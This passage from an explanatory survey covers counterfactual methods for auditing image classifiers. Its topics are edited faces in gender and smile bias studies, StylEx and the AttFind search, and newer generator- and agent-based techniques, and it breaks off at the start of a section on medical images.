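Suppose an edit changes 1,000 faces, of which the detector originally classified 500 as smiling. If 60 faces flip in each direction, classification sensitivity is zero, although 120 decisions have changed. If 90 faces flip to "smiling" and 30 flip away, sensitivity is 0.06, with the same total number of flips. Because opposite flips cancel out in this measure, Denton and colleagues also counted the flips in each direction separately. In the second case, 18% of the "not smiling" faces flipped, compared with 6% of the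 "smiling" faces.

They also kept the signed average because it shows whether an attribute shifts decisions in one direction. A detector that responds erratically to every edit often changes its decision but has no bias for or against makeup. They therefore considered the average of absolute changes useful, but less relevant to systematic bias.

### What changed the smile detector's answer

The researchers drew random codes and moved them by different amounts along the directions for five attributes. The average score changed roughly in proportion to the size of the step. When they kept only faces with starting scores between 0.3 and 0.7, the scores changed more, and the differences between attributes were larger. These faces, like leaf B, started close to the threshold, and their classification sensitivity was much larger than their score sensitivity.

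The paper shows faces whose classification flips when their age, hair colour, stubble or makeup changes, even though the mouths look nearly identical to a human viewer. Random instability is an unlikely explanation, because the detector gave consistent answers for neighbouring codes. When the researchers generated images from codes on the lines between pairs of smiling faces, the detector classified 98% of them as smiling.

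Error rates on ordinary photographs had already suggested that makeup mattered. Among people who were not smiling, the detector reported a smile for 19.0% of those with heavy makeup and 12.3% of those without. Among people who were smiling, it missed the smile for 4.1% of those with heavy makeup and 9.8% of those without. Both differences would arise if makeup pushed the detector towards "smiling", or if the detector responded to something else that tends to accompany makeup in photographs of celebrities.

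Changing makeup alone would distinguish between these explanations, but the makeup direction also changed the style or colour of the hair, and sometimes changed its length or added or removed a beard. Balancing the groups by the "Male" label had reduced this entanglement but not removed it. A flip along this direction therefore shows that the detector responds to something other than the mouth, but not necessarily to makeup.

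Denton and colleagues proposed asking people to compare each pair of images and report which other attributes seemed to have changed. Averaging the answers would give a sensitivity score for human perception, which an auditor could compare with the detector's. Denton and colleagues inspected images themselves but left the larger study for later. They also warned that the latent space contains no information about cause and effect. Making a face older can reasonably turn its hair grey, but adding makeup should not give it new hair, and only a causal graph of the attributes could record that difference.

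### Skin tone and the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

Gender classifiers estimate from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial classifiers on their Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on any other group.

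This was an observational study, meaning it compared photographs as they were. The benchmark has similar numbers of men and women and of light- and dark-skinned people, but these groups also differ in hairstyle, facial structure and makeup. An experimental study instead changes one factor.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, ran such an experiment on skin tone. They worked at IBM and tested the company's commercial classifier on a close copy of the benchmark. The classifier was right for 82.5% of dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. They then lightened or darkened the skin in each photograph by changing only its brightness. The average score for dark-skinned women barely changed, and the researchers concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect.

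Their count of flips is less reassuring. The classifier was 82.5% accurate on the 212 dark-skinned women, so it misclassified about 37 of them. Lightening the skin in the images with the more realistic of the two recolouring methods corrected 9 of these, which is 4% of the group but roughly a quarter of the errors. The cruder method corrected 5.

The researchers noticed that most of the misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair, and they compared accuracy by hair length:

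| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy with long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

Hair length can account for only part of the 16-point accuracy gap between the two groups of women. If 46% of the dark-skinned women had short hair instead of 72%, and accuracy at each hair length stayed the same, their overall accuracy would rise by about 4 percentage points (0.26 × 17).

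Muthukumar and colleagues also trained classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. The better one was right for about 80% of dark-skinned women and more than 95% of everyone else. They concluded that hair length was not the cause either, and suggested differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks instead. The accuracy gap can therefore arise without any information about hair, but the commercial classifier may still have used hair when the picture included it. Testing this directly would have required changing only the hair, which the researchers thought too difficult.

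### Grids of matched faces

To make that test possible, Balakrishnan and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a publicly available face generator, to produce 5,000 random faces. They paid people to rate each face for perceived gender, hair length, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling and facial hair. An existing classifier could have labelled the faces for less money, but if it tended to mistake short-haired women for men, that error would have carried over into the latent directions.

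For each attribute, they fitted a linear model to the codes and ratings. As in the earlier study, this gives a vector n perpendicular to a boundary. Vectors for different attributes are usually not at right angles to each other, which is one source of entanglement. In a two-dimensional latent space, for example, the vector for gender might be n_g = (1, 0) and the vector for hair length n_h = (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 1 along n_h would then raise the hair model's output by 1 and the gender model's output by n_h·n_g = 0.6. In the real generator, faces similarly looked more masculine as their hair got shorter.

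Orthogonalisation removes the overlap by subtracting the part of n_h that lies along n_g:

v_h = n_h − (n_h·n_g) × n_g = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8).

Scaled to length 1, the new direction is (0, 1). A step of length 1 along it leaves the gender model's output unchanged. It raises the hair model's output by 0.8, so the step must be 1.25 times as long to have the same effect on hair as a step along n_h. With more than two attributes, the method subtracts n_h's projection onto the span of the other vectors.

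In the example images, orthogonalisation removed the unwanted change in gender. It made little difference to the skin colour direction, which was already almost perpendicular to the others. The correction depends on how well the linear models describe the faces, and it covers only attributes that people have rated. It also works poorly when two vectors are nearly parallel, because the subtraction leaves little of the original direction, and the long step needed to compensate may produce unrealistic faces.

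The researchers used the corrected directions to build 1,000 grids of matched faces, which they call transects. For each grid, they took a random code and moved it to a point where the models for skin colour, hair length and gender all gave neutral scores. From there they moved along the three directions together, with two settings for each, to produce eight faces covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. The faces otherwise looked as similar as the generator allowed.

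People then rated all 8,000 faces, because the generator did not always produce what the researchers intended. For example, annotators saw one face that was meant to look female as male, and the analysis used their judgment. Five people rated each image on each of the seven attributes and on how fake it looked. Including the first 5,000 faces, this came to 520,000 ratings (13,000 faces × 8 questions × 5 people), which cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each and took around ten hours.

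The researchers discarded faces that looked fake or fell between their categories for gender, skin colour or hair length, which left 5,713. They also removed children and teenagers, because the parliament photographs show only adults, and analysed the remaining 5,335. At least a third of the grids must have lost one or more faces, so the main comparisons are between groups of similar faces rather than between the eight members of a complete grid.

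### Adjusting for what still changed

Even with orthogonalisation, some edits changed more than one attribute. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, for example. The researchers used the human ratings to adjust for such changes with a logistic regression:

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇.

Here p is the expected error of the gender classifier. Each x is 1 if the face belongs to a category, such as short hair or dark skin, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β for a category estimates how much membership changes the log odds of an error when the other rated attributes stay the same. If β were 0.7, membership would roughly double the odds of an error.

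This estimate is causal only if the effects of the attributes add up in the way the formula assumes, and they did not always do so. The difference in errors between male and female faces was fairly steady among adults but varied among children and older people.

The regression must also include every attribute that affects the result. After collecting the ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that changing an image of a dark-skinned man into one of a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. Earrings could help a classifier recognise these faces as female, so they might have hidden a weakness on dark-skinned women, the group at the centre of the dispute.

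Finally, the regression should leave out any variable that the attribute under study changes. If ageing a face turns its hair grey and the grey hair causes the error, adjusting for grey hair would make age seem harmless.

### Two test sets, two explanations

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers, one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset more balanced by race, gender and age. On the parliament photographs, both made the most mistakes on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had.

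The same two classifiers produced a different pattern on the generated faces. They still made more mistakes on women than on men, and the errors rose when women had shorter hair. Changing skin tone while gender and hair length stayed the same had no consistent effect. In the regression, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, while skin colour had a negligible effect. Hair length seemed to make little difference for men, but the added beards may explain this, since long hair and a beard would push the classifier in opposite directions.

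The classifiers were the same in both tests, so the different patterns must come from the test images. Balakrishnan and colleagues think the patterns probably differ because hair length, skin colour and gender are correlated in the parliament photographs. By their measurements, the benchmark contains very few light-skinned women with short hair, which makes it hard to separate the effect of hair length from that of skin colour. However, the line between short and long hair is partly a matter of judgment, and Muthukumar and colleagues had counted 46% of the light-skinned women as short-haired.

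Facial structure is another possible explanation. Most of the dark-skinned people in the benchmark are from African countries, and their features may differ from those of the Europeans in ways that affect a classifier. Darkening the skin of a generated face may not reproduce these differences. StyleGAN2 also tended to generate faces that looked white, although the researchers partly corrected for this. The grids are therefore good evidence that skin tone alone had little effect on these two classifiers, but weaker evidence that hair length explains the errors on real dark-skinned women.

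The experiment and the observational study measure different things, so the experiment does not overturn the observational finding. Observational error rates show which groups a classifier would misclassify most often in a population like the one in the photographs. If a classifier often mistakes short-haired women for men, and short hair is more common among dark-skinned women, then dark-skinned women will be misclassified more often even if skin tone has no effect on the classifier's decisions.

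An experiment is more useful than an observational study for deciding how to fix the classifier. The parliament results suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data. The grid results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone, as well as children, teenagers and perhaps older people. Balakrishnan and colleagues also argue that experimental effects hold for populations with other mixtures of attributes, whereas observational error rates apply only to the population sampled.

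They trained their own classifiers so that other researchers could repeat the work, since companies can change commercial systems without notice. Their findings about skin tone therefore do not establish what caused the three commercial systems' errors. They also report error rates for groups of faces, and these rates do not show whether longer hair would have changed the decision about a particular woman.

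*Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) tested FairFace's public gender classifier on individual faces, using a tool that let a user edit attributes one after another. Adding makeup to one face barely changed the score. Shortening the hair as well had a much larger effect. Removing most of the same person's facial hair flipped the decision from male to female. These examples fit the results from the grids, but they cover only a few faces, and one makeup edit also brightened the lighting.

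### Matched faces in other tasks

The result for skin tone does not apply to every kind of face analysis. Face recognition systems decide whether two photographs show the same person, so a test needs several images of each face. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, generated 600 artificial people and varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each. Because these people were not real, their identities could not be looked up. Nine people judged whether each pair of images showed the same person, and their consensus served as the correct answer.

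Using 10,200 faces and 555,000 ratings, Liang and colleagues found that three public recognition models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones. This does not contradict the 2020 result, because the task and the edited factor were both different. Liang and colleagues edited perceived race, which includes the shape of facial features as well as skin colour.

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used matched faces to test CLIP, a widely used OpenAI model that they had not trained themselves. CLIP measures how well a picture fits a piece of text. The researchers compared 18,000 generated faces with phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". Age, gender and race all affected the results. Smiling had a larger effect than age, and lighting had about the same effect as age.

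Some of the patterns in these matched faces disappeared when Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on two collections of real photographs. In the generated images, for example, CLIP rated young Black women as the most competent, and the rating fell steadily with age. This trend was far less clear in the real photographs, probably because expression, lighting and pose also varied. An observational study can therefore miss a bias as well as attribute one to the wrong factor. The study sets no threshold on CLIP's similarity score, so its results show which factors mattered most but not whether changing one would have changed a decision.

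*Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) used pairs of images that differ in one attribute to test five programs that detect computer-generated faces. The study reports the size and sign of each effect, as Denton and colleagues did. The programs recognised generated faces of men less often than generated faces of women.

Better observational data can also reveal the role of hair. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, with their consent. The labels include hairstyle, lighting, camera settings, and each person's self-reported pronouns and ancestry. Face verification was less accurate for people who use "she/her", and the researchers traced this to greater variation in their hairstyles. With such labels, an analyst can compare people who are alike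 in many recorded ways, but an unrecorded difference may still explain a gap in accuracy.

### From latent directions to written instructions

Recent methods still learn directions from labels. In 2026, Bender and colleagues studied a CelebA classifier for blond hair, trained on data in which gender predicted hair colour 98% of the time. Moving an image along a single direction across such a classifier's decision boundary can change hair colour, makeup and apparent gender together. Their method finds one direction per label, all at once, by computing the set of directions that best matches the labels while keeping every pair at right angles (orthogonal Procrustes). Balakrishnan and colleagues had fitted each direction separately and corrected it afterwards. With separate directions for hair colour and gender, an auditor can test whether changing either one alone flips the decision.

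Image editors now follow written instructions, so other researchers no longer need a latent direction. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They instructed a Google image model to change only the race and gender of each face, producing ten versions of each photograph, or 480 images. The clothes, pose and background were meant to stay the same. In a check, the intended race and gender were both recognisable in 97.9% of the images.

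The researchers showed these images to models that take both pictures and text, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025. In one test, they gave a model two versions of the same photograph, one male and one female, and asked which person appeared to earn more. The models chose the male version more often, but they chose the female version more often when asked which person they would feel more comfortable approaching. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and kept only the consistent answers, to rule out a preference for whichever image came first.

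They also compared their edited images with an earlier set of uncontrolled photographs. When Gemini estimated salaries, its answers for women and for men differed from its overall pattern about twice as much with the uncontrolled photographs as with the edited images. Context therefore seems to have exaggerated the gender difference, whereas it had hidden differences in the CLIP study. For estimates of education, the uncontrolled photographs increased some racial differences and reduced others.

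Entanglement is still a problem for these editors. Chen and colleagues allowed small changes to the hairstyle where a face would otherwise have looked implausible, and they acknowledge that the edits may also have altered apparent age or expression. Some of the measured effect of gender may be an effect of hair. Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* quotes Alice Xiang, who led the 2025 data collection, as saying that vision-language models often associate long hair with "she/her" and short hair with "he/him". Given this entanglement, Chen and colleagues present their results as differences under one particular editing procedure, not as the effect of race or gender in isolation.

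Software can catch some unintended edits. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that marks the region an edit should affect, aligns the original and edited images, and counts the changed pixels inside and outside that region. An edit passes only if it changes enough inside the region and little outside it. This check would catch a change to the background of a portrait, but not a makeup edit that also made the face look younger, because the makeup and apparent age both change within the same region.

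## Cats, leaves and retinas: finding the few attributes that flip a decision

With labelled directions and written instructions, an auditor can test only the factors that someone has thought to name, and may not know what to name when asking why a classifier calls a leaf sick. *Explaining in Style* introduces StylEx, a method that finds candidate factors without labels. The Google team trained a new generator for each classifier and searched the generator's latent code for single numbers that, when changed, shift the classifier's score. A person then looks at the altered pictures and works out what each number controls. The team uses the word "attribute" for whatever a single number controls.

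O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had also trained a generator for each classifier without labels, but they learned one or two influential factors from small greyscale images. StylEx works on colour photographs of faces, animals, leaves and retinas, and chooses its attributes from thousands of numbers.

### Style coordinates

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, the face generator that Balakrishnan and colleagues used for their grids. As Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, explain, StyleGAN2 has three latent codes, each computed from the one before:

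- z, a random draw of 512 numbers
- w, another 512 numbers, which a small network computes from z
- s, the styles, which a learned linear formula in each layer computes from w

Each layer of the generator holds many feature maps, which are grids that record where a certain pattern occurs in the picture. A style, or style coordinate, sets how strongly the layer uses one of these maps. The standard StyleGAN2, which makes images 1,024 pixels on a side, has 9,088 style coordinates.

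StylEx uses individual style coordinates as its latent directions. Changing one coordinate affects only one feature map, and often only one visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils, whereas a step in z or w changes the strength of many maps at once.

### Keeping the details that the classifier uses

An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns to make convincing pictures, but these can lack the details that a particular classifier needs. One of the StylEx classifiers detects diabetic macular edema (DME), a swelling at the centre of the retina. Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, note that a generator trained only on retinal images will not necessarily reproduce the fine signs of a disease. When the Google team trained one this way, it generated only healthy retinas.

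They made two additions to prevent this. First, they conditioned the generator G on the classifier's output C(x) for a photograph x. They appended C(x) to the code w that the encoder E produces from x, so the styles the generator computes can depend directly on that output. Second, they added a classifier loss, which penalises the generator if the classifier's outputs for the photograph and its reconstruction x′ = G(E(x), C(x)) differ.

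The generator and encoder train together to minimise

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

- L_adv is the usual GAN loss for fooling the discriminator.
- L_reg comes from StyleGAN2 and encourages steps of equal size in the code to produce changes of similar size in the image.
- L_rec = ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁ measures reconstruction error. The first term adds up the pixel differences. The second compares the two images as a pretrained vision network represents them, which is closer to how people judge similarity. The third encodes the reconstruction again and compares the two codes.
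- L_cls = Σ_y C_y(x′) × ln[C_y(x′)/C_y(x)] is the classifier loss, a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities.

Suppose the classifier gives a leaf a 0.9 probability of being sick but its reconstruction only 0.6. The classifier loss is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31, whereas it would be zero if the probabilities matched. L_rec and L_cls therefore train the model to meet the two conditions for a faithful reconstruction.

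The published formula leaves out the weights inside L_rec. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues tried to replicate the work and wrote to the Google team for missing details. Their paper, *[Re] Explaining in Style* (2022), lists a weight of 1 for the pixel term and 0.1 for each of the other two.

### The AttFind search

After training, a search called AttFind looks for the style coordinates that matter. To find what would make the classifier call a leaf healthy, it starts with a set of leaves that the classifier calls sick and proceeds as follows:

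1. Raise one style coordinate of one leaf by a fixed step, generate the new image, and record the change in the "healthy" logit. The logit is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability, like the sum inside the sigmoid in the earlier leaf example. Then lower the coordinate instead and record that change too.
2. Do this for every coordinate and every leaf, and average the changes over the leaves.
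3. Discard any coordinate for which raising and lowering both increase the average logit.
4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
5. Remove the leaves whose logit rose by more than a threshold t under that change. They count as explained.
6. Average again over the remaining leaves and choose the next coordinate. Stop when no leaves remain or the list has reached its maximum length.

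A later medical version, described in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), shifts each coordinate by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. It also ranks coordinates differently, by the share of images whose prediction changes by more than 0.15.

An invented example with six sick leaves shows how removing the explained leaves affects the result. The numbers are increases in the "healthy" logit, and t is 1.

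| Change | Leaves 1–3 (each) | Leaves 4–6 (each) | Average in round 1 | Average in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer spots | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.10 | already chosen |
| Fainter halos around spots | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Greener base | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

The search picks spots first and removes leaves 1 to 3. In the second round it picks the greener base, even though halos had a higher average in the first round. These two changes explain all six leaves, whereas the top two in a simple ranking, spots and halos, would explain only three.

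AttFind thus produces a short global list of the main factors, chosen to cover as many images as possible. The list is not a complete ranking, because it omits the halos, which affect leaves 1 to 3 almost as much as the spots do.

### What the search can miss

Averaging hides any attribute that raises the logit for some images and lowers it for others, as it did for stroke thickness in upright and slanted digits. Step 3 can also remove an attribute that the classifier depends on. In the earlier example of leaning digits, AttFind would discard the coordinate for slant because leaning an upright digit in either direction raises its score.

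AttFind also tests coordinates one at a time, so it can't find two coordinates that matter only in combination. In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) ran AttFind on a StylEx model of chest X-rays with 3,040 coordinates and 600 images per disease. Trying both directions means about 3.6 million altered images for each disease, and the search took 12 hours. Testing all the pairs would take too long, because the same coordinates form about 4.6 million pairs.

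To save time, Atad and colleagues searched eight principal directions instead of single coordinates. Each direction changes many coordinates together. The search took five minutes and flipped the decision for 91% to 95% of the images, depending on the disease, compared with 94% to 96% for AttFind. But changing many coordinates together may also change several visible properties, which is the entanglement that single coordinates were meant to avoid.

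Le Coz and colleagues used the gradient of the classifier's output to rank all the style coordinates without altering each one in turn. This requires access to the classifier's weights, and a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. AttFind needs only the classifier's outputs and measures the effect of a visible change, though training the StylEx generator uses the classifier's gradient.

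### Explaining one image

*Explaining in Style* gives two ways to explain a single decision. One of them, independent selection, changes each attribute on AttFind's list separately and reports those that change the image's logit most. The user can then see which attributes mattered most for that image and whether changing any one of them would have reversed the decision.

The attributes that matter most for one image can differ from those that matter most across many images. When van de Geijn and colleagues ran AttFind on the Google team's classifier for perceived age, the top four attributes overall were skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. For one face, Independent selection gave glasses, white hair, coverage of the neck, a receding hairline and "shiny white hair". Two of these five concern white hair, so separate coordinates don't always correspond to factors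 a person would consider separate.

Subset selection is for images where no single change flips the decision. It starts with the change that has the largest effect, then adds the change that increases that effect most, and repeats this step until the decision flips. In one of the paper's examples, three changes to a sick leaf each had a small effect on the score, but together they made the classifier classify it as healthy. The decision for leaf A in the first section also flipped only after two changes.

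With ten attributes there are 1,023 combinations, and this greedy search tries at most 55 of them (10 + 9 + … + 1). It still finds the smallest number of changes that flips the decision if their effects on the logit add up, but it may not if they interact. Suppose a flip requires the logit to rise by 3. Change A adds 1.5, and changes B and C add 1 each, but B and C together add 3, while A with either of them adds only 2.5. The search starts with A and ends with all three changes, although B and C would have been enough. An attribute in the final set may therefore be unnecessary for the flip. The formal definitions of necessary and sufficient factors address this possibility.

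### How many decisions flipped

The Google team tested StylEx on classifiers with at least 95% accuracy. For each classifier, they took 1,000 random images and measured how often changing up to ten of the top attributes flipped the decision. They compared StylEx with two simpler versions that use an ordinary StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier. One still uses AttFind to select attributes. The other uses an earlier method by Zongze Wu and colleagues, which picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the two classes.

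| Classifier | Ordinary generator, Wu's selection | Ordinary generator, AttFind | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas with or without DME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Age, as perceived | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Gender, as perceived | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

The first two columns differ only in how they select coordinates, so comparing them shows how much intervention adds to correlation. Wu's method, which was designed to find coordinates for known labels rather than to explain a classifier, finds coordinates that tend to differ between young and old faces. AttFind changes each coordinate and measures the classifier's response. On the age classifier, AttFind's coordinates flipped 93.0% of images, compared with 16.9% for Wu's.

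The last two columns show the effect of training the generator with the classifier. This made almost no difference for faces, but it raised the flip rate from 58.2% to 91.2% for leaves and from 0% to 100% for retinas. The Google team's explanation is that sick leaves and diseased retinas differ from healthy ones in small, local details, which an ordinary generator is less likely to reproduce.

The attributes also made sense for these classifiers. The project website for *Explaining in Style* lists the top two for retinas as exudates and cotton wool spots, both known signs of retinal disease, and the top two for leaves as the base colour and a rotten tip. Lang and Mosseri stress that the method explains a classifier, not reality. If a classifier relied on an irrelevant property of the photographs, a successful search would find that property instead.

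The evidence for the effect of classifier training comes from the Google team's own experiments. Van de Geijn and colleagues wanted to test it but ran out of time. The Google team had told them that training one model took about a week on eight graphics processors, and had released only one trained model and no training code. Van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt the system and trained it on small images of the digits 8 and 9, but the reconstruction error often stopped improving, and some runs never recovered. In the run they present as successful, the classifier labelled every digit an 8, so the generator could not learn from it what distinguishes an 8 from a 9.

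Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) got further in another replication with the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*. They trained models on three datasets and found that the attributes could flip decisions and that people could identify them "to a certain degree". Their images had a much lower resolution and poorer quality than the originals, so they do not consider their results directly comparable.

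### Can people tell the attributes apart?

An attribute that flips a decision is useful as an explanation only if people can see what it changes. To test whether they can, the Google team showed participants four short animations. The two on the left showed the same attribute changing in different images. Participants had to pick which of the two on the right also showed that attribute, while the other showed a different one. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

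| Classifier | Wu's selection | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Perceived age | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Cats or dogs | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the test with 30 people and got 0.94 for gender and 0.98 for age. Wu's leaf attributes were about as easy to recognise as those from StylEx, but changing them flipped the classifier's decision for only 14.6% of the leaves, so an attribute that is easy to recognise may have little effect on the classifier.

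Other participants described each change in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. In the replication, for eight of the ten attributes, at least 70% of people used the same word. The most common words for the other two were "bright" (37%), for a change to the skin, and "tooth" (30%), for a change around the mouth.

Both tests measure whether people recognise a change, so they can miss other changes that occur with it. Suppose a coordinate always added glasses and slightly aged the skin. Participants would match the animations correctly and write "glasses", but the age classifier might be responding to the skin.

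### Could training on the classifier bias the result?

StylEx is somewhat circular, because its generator learns from the classifier's output and the search then looks for parts of the generator that change that output. The flips are genuine in one sense, since the classifier receives only the finished image and has no access to the code behind it. But the training could make the explanation misleading in two ways.

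The generator may link the classifier's output to properties that correlate with it but don't influence it. Suppose again that a classifier responds only to yellowing, but yellow leaves also tend to have spots. A generator that receives the output "sick" can learn to draw both, and a single coordinate may then control them. The spots and the yellowing would fade together in the altered image, and a viewer could easily conclude that the spots influenced the decision.

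The classifier loss could also encourage the generator to make faint pixel changes that people do not notice, because the loss is low whenever the reconstruction gets the right score. The other losses discourage such changes but don't rule them out. The user studies would not detect them, because participants could judge only what they saw.

The age classifier's decisions flipped almost as often with an ordinary generator as with one trained with the classifier, so that training cannot account for most of the flips. Le Coz and colleagues similarly found influential coordinates in an ordinary StyleGAN2 trained on clean and corrupted digits. Changing these coordinates added noise, deformed the digit or hid part of it. But for retinas, every flip depended on training the generator with the classifier. The retinal attributes match known signs of disease, which is reassuring but does not show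 that those signs alone caused the flips.

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) uses a newer test that can detect hidden patterns. A second classifier is trained from scratch to imitate the first, and a flip counts only if both classifiers change their decision. A hidden pattern usually depends on the particular weights of one network, so it is unlikely to change both decisions. On synthetic pictures of squares, only 17.5% of the paper's own method's images passed, while four earlier methods ranged from 0% to 36%. The Google team counted every flip of the original classifier, so its rates are not comparable with these.

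### When a flip takes many changes

Ten changes flipped the classifier's decision on only a quarter of the cat and dog images, while 40 changes flipped it on 94%. The Google team attributes the need for so many changes to the large visual differences between the two animals. A dog with slit pupils still has a dog's ears, muzzle and fur, any of which may be enough to keep the decision the same.

The number of changes also depends on the method. StylEx uses a fixed step, so an image that starts far from the threshold needs more changes than one that starts close to it, even if the classifier weighs the same factors in both. A style coordinate can also cover only part of a factor, as the two kinds of white hair suggest, so 40 coordinates may correspond to far fewer properties that a person would name.

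Van der Vleuten and colleagues found that the images became less realistic as more attributes were changed, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A flip after 40 changes is therefore weaker evidence about how the classifier treats real photographs than a flip after one.

A flip that takes many changes also doesn't establish whether changing one factor would have changed the decision. The published flip rates combine images that needed one change with images that needed ten. The 91.2% rate for leaves therefore means that the top attributes together were enough to flip most decisions, not that any one of them determined the outcome for a particular leaf.

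### Finding and naming attributes automatically

StylEx requires a new generator for every classifier and a person to name each attribute. Later methods were designed to remove one or both requirements.

Bender and Morik avoid the new generator. They run a collection of images through a pretrained vision network and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the resulting descriptions vary most. This requires no labels, but a person still has to look at the results, since a direction of large variation may not correspond to anything meaningful.

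They also handle the step size differently. They approximate the classifier's score by a·z, where z is the network's description of the image and zero is the threshold. To flip the decision along a direction v, they add

−2 × (a·z)/(a·v) × v

to z, which turns the score a·z into −a·z. Any direction with some effect on the score can then flip the decision in this approximation, and what varies is how far the image has to move. With a score of 3, a direction with a·v = 1 needs a step of 6, while one with a·v = 0.1 needs a step of 60 and may well produce an unnatural image. StylEx fixes the step and checks for a flip, whereas this method fixes the flip and finds the step.

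In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) first use a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to list attributes and their subtypes, such as "beard" and "goatee", from sample images. An image editor applies each attribute, and the search keeps those with the highest scores and tries their subtypes and combinations. Changing either the lip colour or the eye makeup of one face had little effect on an age classifier, but changing both made it rate the person as much younger. Adding a collar made another classifier more likely to call an animal a dog.

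Kazimi and colleagues report that people chose the correct attribute of an edited bird from four options 88.4% of the time with their method and 76.5% of the time with StylEx. The comparison favours their method because only its participants saw the attribute's name next to the picture. Another group's average ratings for how well the edits avoided unrelated changes were only about 3.2 on a scale of one to five. The method also can't find attributes missing from the language model's list, which Kazimi and colleagues consider a particular risk in specialised fields. StylEx doesn't use a list, so it can find attributes that nobody would have thought to write down.

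When there are only a few named factors, an exhaustive search is possible. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) studies a classifier that decides whether a photograph is private. The method describes the photograph in short tags, such as "woman" or "romantic moment", and tests every combination of up to three tags. Ten tags give 175 combinations, including pairs that a greedy search could miss. To remove a tag, the method subtracts the tag's numerical representation from the image's and runs the classifier on the result. This is fast because it doesn't generate an edited picture, but it also means a person has no picture to inspect. Entanglement also remains a problem, since subtracting "baby" weakened "one year old" as well.

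*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses an AI agent to run the whole investigation. The agent guesses which attribute a model relies on, tests the guess by generating or editing images, and writes a conclusion. It then checks the conclusion on new images with and without the attribute, and starts again if the model's scores don't fit. It found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

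To measure how often the agent was right, Li and colleagues built models that relied on attributes they had chosen. Ten relied on two attributes each. Five of those needed both, such as a bench detector that responds fully only to wooden benches on a beach, and the agent identified both attributes in four of them. For the other five, either attribute was enough, such as wood or a beach, and the agent identified both in only one. Li and colleagues think it stopped looking once it had found one attribute that worked. An explanation that mentions only the wood would wrongly imply that repainting a wooden bench on a beach to look like metal would change the detector's decision, when the beach alone is enough.

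## Medical images: what doctors learned from changing one attribute

Naming an attribute in a retinal image or chest X-ray takes specialist knowledge, so two research teams asked doctors to interpret the altered images. Lang and colleagues at Google applied StylEx to eight medical predictions in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin growths that look like it in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*.

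Both teams found factors that doctors use. They also found that eyeliner and the tint of a photograph changed the classifiers' output. Altering an image cannot show whether such a factor has any causal connection with the disease.

### Eight predictions and an expert panel

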